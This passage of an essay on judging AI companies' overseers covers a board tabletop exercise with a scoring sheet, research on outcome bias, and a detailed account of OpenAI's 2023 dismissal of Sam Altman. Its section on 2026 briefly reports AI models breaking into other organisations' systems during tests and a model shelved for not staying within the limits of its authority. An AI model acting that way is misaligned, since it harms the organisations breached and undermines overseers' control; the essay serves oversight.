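| 2:25 | Nothing new | Write down what they would do differently, while the markers score alone |
| 2:35 | The documents that nobody asked for | Discuss them with the markers until 3:00 |

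The organiser holds back four documents: the engineers' emails, the full computer log behind the alert, a note of how long each group of testers let the model work, and an objection from a member of the internal advisory group. Members get a document only if they ask for it or ask a question it would answer. They get the emails and the objection if they ask "Did anyone on the staff object?", but only a sincere "no" from the chief executive if they ask "Is there anything else we should know?" Requests for the emails count only before 1:45, when the journalist reveals they exist.

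The emails have a real precedent. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a syndicated New York Times report, describes messages that two OpenAI employees sent to executives months before the company's models attacked Hugging Face. The employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said that no new security measures followed. OpenAI said it took such concerns seriously.

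OpenAI employees in the same report say that Altman is not closely involved in security, and that Greg Brockman and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make many of the daily decisions. A committee that questions only the chief executive may be asking the wrong person. In the exercise, the chief executive should answer some technical questions with "I don't know", so that the markers can see whether members ask to question someone who does know.

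| What the markers look for | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for missing evidence | Nobody obtains a withheld document | Members obtain one | Members obtain two or more |
| Opposes the chief executive | Everyone goes along | Someone objects but gives way without new evidence | Someone proposes another course, gives reasons and holds to it unless the evidence changes |
| Questions the main test | Members accept the result | They ask how the test worked | They find out that the outside testers gave the model longer |
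| Responds to the alert | No decision | A late decision | A decision by the deadline, either to stop or to continue on evidence of a false alarm |
| Knows its powers | Members ask management's lawyer whether they may halt the release | They know, but not who would carry out the order | They know both |
| Considers a middle course | Only yes or no | Members discuss a limited release | They also identify a danger that a limited release would leave |
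| Informs the authorities | Nobody mentions it | Someone mentions it | Members name a person and a deadline |
| Sets terms for a restart | They accept the repair team's word | They ask for an independent check | They also write down what the check must show |

The maximum is 16 points. A committee that scores zero in either of the first two rows fails, whatever its total. The markers should also record who asked each question and who objected, because one active member could earn most of the committee's points.

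The private notes help test independence. If a member writes "delay" at 1:10 and votes for release 25 minutes later, the markers should look for something in the discussion that justified the change. If they find only pressure from the chief executive, the member has failed to oppose management, although a transcript might show only polite agreement. If all the members write "release" before any discussion, they more likely failed to understand the situation than lacked the courage to object.

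Two outsiders should mark the exercises, one who knows how companies test AI models and one who has run emergency exercises. Neither should have ties to the company or its rivals. They should score separately before comparing notes, then send the results to whoever appoints the committee's members. Nuclear plants mostly grade their own drills while NRC inspectors observe, which makes sense when there are dozens of tasks to grade each year. A committee that holds only two exercises a year can have outsiders mark both.

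In about half of the exercises, the alert should be harmless and the outside testers mistaken. Otherwise members will learn that the right answer is always to stop. The chief executive should still press them to skip a check, so that they have something to oppose. The scoring sheet works for both versions because it gives no points simply for halting or approving a release.

An appointer could run a one-hour version of the exercise with candidates for a seat, with actors playing the other members. It would complement the interviews in a fit and proper assessment, where candidates explain their past decisions, by showing how they react to a chief executive who is losing patience.

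### What exercises cannot reproduce

In an exercise, the actor playing the chief executive can talk about a falling share price, but no one's savings depend on the vote. Members keep the same colleagues and friends afterwards, whereas the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 faced a revolt by staff and investors within days. Actors can telephone as angry investors, and the organiser can plant a hostile news story, but everyone knows the exercise will be over in three hours. A real crisis can last for weeks and may leave members too tired to read another report.

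Organisers also can't write a scenario they haven't imagined. In October 2016, British officials spent three days on Exercise Cygnus, which rehearsed an influenza pandemic. The pandemic that reached Britain in 2020 came from a coronavirus, and ministers had to decide on lockdowns and mass testing, which the influenza plans had not prepared them for. An AI company could ask outsiders to write some scenarios without consulting its staff, who are likely to imagine the failures they already watch for. This would widen the range of surprises but could not cover all of them.

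Participants also learn what the markers want. After one exercise, they will know that the organiser hides documents, and may ask for everything to score points. Changing the scenario helps, as does having a nervous engineer hint at the important clue instead of putting it in a document. The markers can also compare the exercise with the minutes of ordinary meetings. If a member asked ten questions in the exercise and none during the last three real release reviews, the exercise has shown only what that member can do while being assessed.

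Publishing the scores would give the company a reason to choose easy scenarios. It would be safer to publish the date of each exercise, how many members took part, and how many of the exposed weaknesses the committee had fixed within six months.

For these reasons, an appointer should give more weight to a failure than to a pass. A member who gives in to an actor will probably give in to a real chief executive, who can offer more and threaten more. A pass is weaker evidence of how the member would act in a real crisis, because the member had nothing to lose by standing up to the actor.

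## Judging overseers after a real decision

A real decision is better evidence of how overseers behave than an exercise, because they have something to lose. But assessors usually know the result by the time they judge the decision, so they may show outcome bias, the tendency to rate a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the people who made it could have known. They may then fault a careful board that was unlucky or approve of a careless one that was lucky.

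### How results distort judgement

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, measured the tendency to judge decisions by their outcomes in five experiments. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average if the man survived and −0.05 if he died, although the odds were the same in both versions.

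Each student rated both versions, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Even so, across 140 pairs of cases, they rated the successful decision higher in 44% and lower in 9%. In a second experiment, 41 students gave more weight to the arguments for a doctor's decision when it turned out well, which may partly explain the difference.

Another experiment used gambles, so that students couldn't suspect the decision-maker of knowing more than they did. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of winning $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice of the gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Even when he took the $200, the gamble's result affected their rating, which was 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. A safety committee that delays a model could likewise be judged more harshly if a rival releases a similar one without trouble.

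The bias also affects whom people trust with the next decision. In the last experiment, 111 students said how willing they were to let another student choose between two decks of cards for both of them. One deck was half red and half black, and the other had an unknown mix. A red card won $20. Among the 56 who then read that the other student had won twice, 18 became more willing and one became less willing. Among the 55 who read that the student had lost twice, five became more willing and 20 became less willing.

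Some of the losers had chosen better than the corresponding winners. These losers switched to the ordinary deck after drawing a black card from the unknown one, while the winners switched away from a deck just after drawing a red card from it.

These were small studies of students, but the main result has held up. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. On average, participants rated the doctor's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. Only 44 participants thought the result shouldn't count, and even they rated successful decisions 1.71 and unsuccessful ones 0.96.

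Fischhoff found in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* that people who knew what had happened thought it had been more likely than others did, and were largely unaware that the knowledge had influenced them. Someone assessing a failed decision may therefore overestimate how obvious the danger was, and then blame the overseers more than even that overestimate would justify.

Results are still some evidence of skill. Baron and Hershey accept that an outsider who doesn't know what information decision-makers had can reasonably count a bad result against them. Suppose an outsider thinks a board is equally likely to be skilful or unskilful, and that dismissing a chief executive goes badly for 30% of skilful boards and 60% of unskilful ones. If a dismissal goes badly, the chance that the board is skilful falls from 50% to 33%. If it goes well, the chance rises to 64%. The outsider should remain unsure either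 way. An assessor who has the board's papers should change their mind less, because the papers already contain much of the information that an outsider would have to infer from the result.

### A method for assessing a decision

An assessor can limit both errors by working in a fixed order:

1. Reconstruct what the overseers knew. Use documents written before the decision, and list separately what the overseers could have learned by asking.
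2. List the options they had, including waiting, and what a well-informed person would have expected from each.
3. Assess the process. Did they check the main claims, hear the other side, consider alternatives and prepare for the likely reactions? Write down the verdict.
4. Look at the result. It may reveal that something is missing from the file, and it may change how likely such a result seems next time. The assessor should change the verdict on the process only because of a fact the overseers had or could have obtained.

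Baron and Hershey found that understanding outcome bias was not enough to remove it, and suggested taking the decision-maker's point of view when re-analysing a decision that turned out badly. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which people showed less outcome bias when they first had to consider the decision-makers' intentions. The Colorado Division of Probation Services' *Trust the process not the product* (2019) applies the idea to reviews of case work. It also advises reviewers to ask staff how they would handle different scenarios, in case the staff are relying on a rule that worked before only by chance.

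Ideally, the person who does the first three steps shouldn't know the result. This is possible for most of a safety committee's decisions, because they are secret. For a famous decision, the assessor can imagine the opposite result and ask whether the criticisms would still apply.

### What happened at OpenAI in November 2023

The best-documented decision by an AI company's overseers is the dismissal of Sam Altman. Much of the evidence emerged in Elon Musk's lawsuit, where jurors heard from the former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley (Fortune, 2026). The dates below come mainly from *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026), OpenAI's announcements, and the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, the sworn testimony of OpenAI's former chief scientist.

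| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2022 | Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, writes a list of complaints about Altman's management, which she apparently shares with him |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT without telling the board in advance |
| October 2023 | Toner publishes an article that criticises OpenAI and praises Anthropic. Sutskever discusses with Altman whether she should leave the board |
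| 16 November 2023 | Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, four of the six directors, sign a document dismissing Altman |
| 17 November | OpenAI announces the dismissal and names Murati interim chief executive. Greg Brockman loses his post as chair of the board and resigns from the company |
| 18 November | The directors discuss a merger with Anthropic's leaders |
| 19–20 November | The board stands by its decision and replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, an outsider. Staff threaten to leave, and Sutskever joins them in calling for Altman's return |
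| 21 November | The board agrees to rehire Altman and Brockman |
| 8 December | A committee of the new board hires the law firm WilmerHale to review the events |
| 8 March 2024 | OpenAI publishes a summary of the review, and Altman rejoins the board |

The announcement (OpenAI, 2023) gave one reason, without examples. After "a deliberative review process", the board had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its work.

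The board had prepared almost nobody for Altman's dismissal. Microsoft, which owned 49% of OpenAI's commercial subsidiary, heard shortly after Altman did, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. The board did not notify other investors, and OpenAI's managers learned of it from the public announcement. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, offered to hire OpenAI's staff to work under Altman. Within days, more than 750 employees had signed a letter threatening to accept, Field reports.

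When Altman returned, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board and D'Angelo stayed, according to The Letter Two's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Resumes Board Role Amid New Appointments, Probe Conclusion* (2024). Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined D'Angelo.

People judging the directors often combine three separate questions: whether the directors were right about Altman, whether they had grounds to act, and whether they acted skilfully.

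### Whether the board was right about the facts

Several people who worked with Altman have supported the charge under oath. Murati testified that he told one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that Toner described a pattern of behaviour rather than a single act, and said she had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. Shivon Zilis, who was also a director at the time, testified that the whole board had been extremely concerned about the release. She is close to Musk, who was suing Altman, but she had sent Altman a friendly message after his dismissal.

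The board's written case was weaker. Sutskever sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, so the memo and her own complaints came largely from one source. The memo claimed, for example, that Y Combinator, where Altman had worked before, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer. Sutskever didn't ask Lightcap about it. Sutskever also said Altman had lied about whether a new model needed to go through an internal safety review, but later admitted he had known this only second-hand.

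When asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view of that episode, he said no, and that he had instead learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

Sutskever estimated his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. He therefore had a reason to protect the company, which makes his refusal to withdraw the accusation more convincing. The same interest gave him a reason to criticise how the old board had acted, so his testimony on that point is less credible. He had also founded a rival company.

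Altman told the court that he believed he was trustworthy, but that there had surely been times when he did not tell the truth, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

WilmerHale could have settled more of this. It interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, but OpenAI's published summary does not state whether Altman had been candid. According to the summary, the board's announcement accurately described the board's decision and reasons, which means the directors meant what they said but leaves open whether they were right. OpenAI did not publish the full report, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024). Zilis complained in court that the public never learned from the review what had really happened.

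The summary also says the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety. This is consistent with Field's account, in which the directors complained of, among other things, false or missing information about safety processes. A director can think a product is safe and still object to misleading information about how the company checked it.

The evidence now public makes the general charge credible, because the complaint about ChatGPT does not depend on Murati or Sutskever. Some of the memo's particular accusations remain unproven. Musk's lawsuit did not settle the matter, because he sued for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, not over Altman's firing. The jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

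### Whether the board had grounds to act

WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". These findings are consistent because a board may dismiss a chief executive it is not obliged to dismiss. It also does not need proof of fraud. Directors can't do their job if they can no longer rely on what the chief executive tells them, and that is serious enough to justify acting.

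Toner testified that she was used to the board "not being very informed about things" and had concluded that Altman was not motivated to help it oversee him. After the review, she and McCauley said in a joint statement that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable" (quoted in Techlife News, *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation*, 2024).

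The harder question is whether these grounds justified dismissing him at once. The board had at least four other options:

- require Altman to report launches and safety problems in writing by fixed deadlines;
- hire outside lawyers to check the accusations while he stayed in his job;
- put him on leave during an inquiry;
- decide to dismiss him, but first secure a successor and prepare an explanation.

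The best argument for acting quickly was the need for secrecy. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he feared that Altman "would just find a way to make" the directors' discussions "disappear". The board's majority was also fragile. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but waited until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. If Toner had left, as Altman and Sutskever had discussed, the board might have lost its chance to remove him.

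This explains why the directors did not want to warn Altman, but they could have checked more without warning him. The memo listed people they might want to speak to. Sutskever knew of no conversations with them, and said it had not occurred to him to speak to several of the witnesses himself. The other directors may have made checks he didn't know about. A lawyer could have compared a few of the accusations with emails and contracts within days. Each extra conversation would have increased the risk of a leak, but the directors were relying on a witness whose account they had not tested.

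The board had good grounds to investigate and impose conditions. Whether it had grounds to dismiss him that week depends on what the directors knew beyond the memo, which the public record does not fully show.

### Whether the board acted skilfully

WilmerHale found that the board acted on a shortened timetable, gave key people no advance notice, made no full inquiry and gave Altman no chance to respond. It also found that the board believed the dismissal would reduce management problems and did not expect it to destabilise the company. These findings are hard to reconcile with the "deliberative review process" described in the board's announcement. Murati testified that the board had not followed "a process that could be trusted". Sutskever agreed that the process was rushed, and blamed the directors' inexperience in board matters.

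The choice of interim chief executive went wrong for a related reason. The board announced that it expected a "seamless transition" under Murati, but within days, as the board prepared to replace her with Shear, she told Altman she hoped Nadella could help reverse the move. Her name was also first on the staff letter. Defending the board, Toner called Murati "remarkably passive" and said she was unwilling to tell staff that her own complaints had contributed to the decision. Field reports that Toner also said Murati had waited to see which side would prevail without realising that her own choice would decide it.

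Toner's frustration is understandable, since Murati knew things that might have changed her colleagues' minds. But before signing anything, the directors needed to ask Murati whether she would serve as interim chief executive, defend the decision to staff and let them describe her evidence. If she had refused, they would have known the post was still unfilled.

The directors also had no message for the people who could wreck the plan. Sutskever recalled that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with its mission. The reply has some logic, because the nonprofit's duty was to humanity and not to the company's survival, but it was a disastrous way to persuade frightened employees. Merger talks with a rival a day after the dismissal are another sign that the directors had not settled beforehand what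 would happen next.

An assessor should be careful about blaming the directors for failing to foresee a revolt by almost the entire staff, because hindsight makes it seem more predictable than it was. Sutskever had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way". There had been warnings, though. Newspapers had reported in October that employees would soon be able to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, which meant many of them stood to lose a lot of money if the company became unstable. Even without predicting 750 signatures, the directors could have seen that staff and Microsoft would want an explanation.

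The criticism of the directors' skill doesn't depend on the result. If employees and Microsoft had accepted the news, the directors would have looked decisive, and commentators might have praised their courage. But the directors would still have relied on untested evidence, denied Altman a hearing and appointed an interim chief executive who had not agreed to defend them. The criticism also doesn't show that they were wrong about Altman, although his return led many people to think it did.

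### What an assessor could have seen in October 2023

OpenAI's board chose its own members, so no outsider had the job of assessing them. Someone who assessed them a month before the dismissal could have found several weaknesses.

| Weakness | From public information | With access to the directors |
|---|---|---|
| Three of the six directors worked for the company | Yes | Yes |
| Several directors had left within the year, and nobody had replaced them | Yes | Yes |
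| The board had learned of ChatGPT's release late | No | Yes, by asking how directors had heard |
| Staff had no anonymous hotline for reporting problems | No | Yes |
| The board had no agreed plan for replacing the chief executive | No | Probably, by asking who would take over tomorrow |
| Toner and Altman were in conflict | Partly, from her article | Yes, by interviewing each alone |
| Murati would support Altman after his dismissal | No | No |

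We can infer that OpenAI had no hotline before March 2024 because it created one in that month's reforms, along with new governance guidelines, new committees and a stricter policy on conflicts of interest.

The most revealing question would have been what the directors had changed since ChatGPT's release almost a year earlier, when they discovered that management could launch a major product without telling them. A capable board would have responded with a written rule requiring advance notice, but no such rule is publicly known. A breach of such a rule would later have been far stronger evidence than a collection of screenshots.

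Anyone who draws up such a list today already knows what happened. Many start-ups have small boards with vacancies and no succession plan, and most never face a revolt. In October 2023, an honest assessor could have said that the board was unprepared for an emergency and needed more members who had experienced one, but could not have predicted that one would come within weeks.

### What the events of 2026 show about overseers

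OpenAI's and Anthropic's responses to the incidents of 2026 should add to the record, but nearly all the public accounts describe management rather than the overseers.

OpenAI paused some training in August after its models broke into another company's systems, and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, then reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority in internal tests. These decisions delayed OpenAI's work and may have reduced its revenue. They look cautious, but no public evidence shows whether the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) proposed them, approved them or heard about them afterwards.

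Zico Kolter testified that the SSC had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, but neither request can have been one of these decisions, because he gave that evidence in Musk's lawsuit, which ended before the summer. Paul Christiano had joined the committee a few weeks before GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved, but that timing alone is not enough to credit him with the decision. The documented action of the OpenAI Foundation's board after the summer's breach was to appoint him, a decision about who should oversee the company and not about a particular model.

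OpenAI was also slow to tell Australia about a breach of a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The delay counts against the company, but we can't judge the SSC's part in it without dates that are not public. If management did not tell the committee about the breach, the fault lies mainly with management, though the committee should have had a rule requiring management to tell it. If the members knew and did not press for disclosure, they failed at one of their main tasks, unless an early announcement would have exposed a weakness that others could still exploit. If they pressed for disclosure and management delayed anyway, the episode would count in their favour.

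Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. In August it announced that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. The company's board, the board's safety and risk committee, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have no documented role in that response. Their members may have demanded the pause, or may only have been told about it.

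These events therefore reveal little about the overseers of either company. An outsider who raises their opinion of the SSC because OpenAI paused, or lowers it because of the breach in Australia, is judging the committee by results it may not have influenced. For each event, the companies could release the dates when management first knew, when it told the overseers, and when it decided what to do, without describing any technical weakness. They would also need to say whether the overseers asked for anything management had not proposed.

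### Learning from near misses and reviews

Serious decisions are too rare for their results to show who is skilful, but near misses, which could have caused serious harm but didn't, are more common. One example is a security alert that reached the committee two days late and turned out to be false. An assessor can examine the same habits after a near miss as after a disaster, including whether members asked for the original evidence and heard from staff who disagreed.

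People tend not to learn from this evidence because they treat a lucky escape as a success. In a 2008 study, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people gave similar ratings to a manager whose space mission had escaped disaster by chance and one whose mission had simply succeeded. A committee can make the same mistake after it approves a model with a known flaw that nobody happens to exploit.

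Reviewers should therefore choose cases before they know the results, or at random. Baron and Hershey point out that people rarely set up an inquiry into a policy that turned out well. If a committee makes 20 significant decisions a year, an outsider could pick four at random and add every near miss. If there were also four near misses, asking five questions about the process in each case would give an appointer 40 answers a year about how the committee works. An appointer who saw the same omission in six of the eight reviews would have found a habit, even though the answers would not be independent, since the same few people took part each time.

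Staff will report near misses only if they expect no punishment for it. Since 1976, US pilots have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, the space agency, instead of to the regulator that licenses them. An AI company could have staff report to someone outside management, who removes names before passing the facts to the committee. This protection shouldn't cover deliberate sabotage or concealment.

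The choice of reviewer and the terms of the review should also be settled in advance. The directors who commissioned the WilmerHale review had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back, and the company then had strong reasons to want the matter closed. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, and they may have acted fairly. But a reviewer chosen before any dispute, with a fixed term and a right to publish findings, would have faced less suspicion. The terms should require a separate answer to each of the three questions about facts, grounds and skill, because the published WilmerHale summary answered only the last two.

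Members' written forecasts would also help a later reviewer if each note listed what the member knew and which options they had rejected. If the notes stay sealed until the review, members can't change the record in hindsight to show more certainty or worry than they had at the time.
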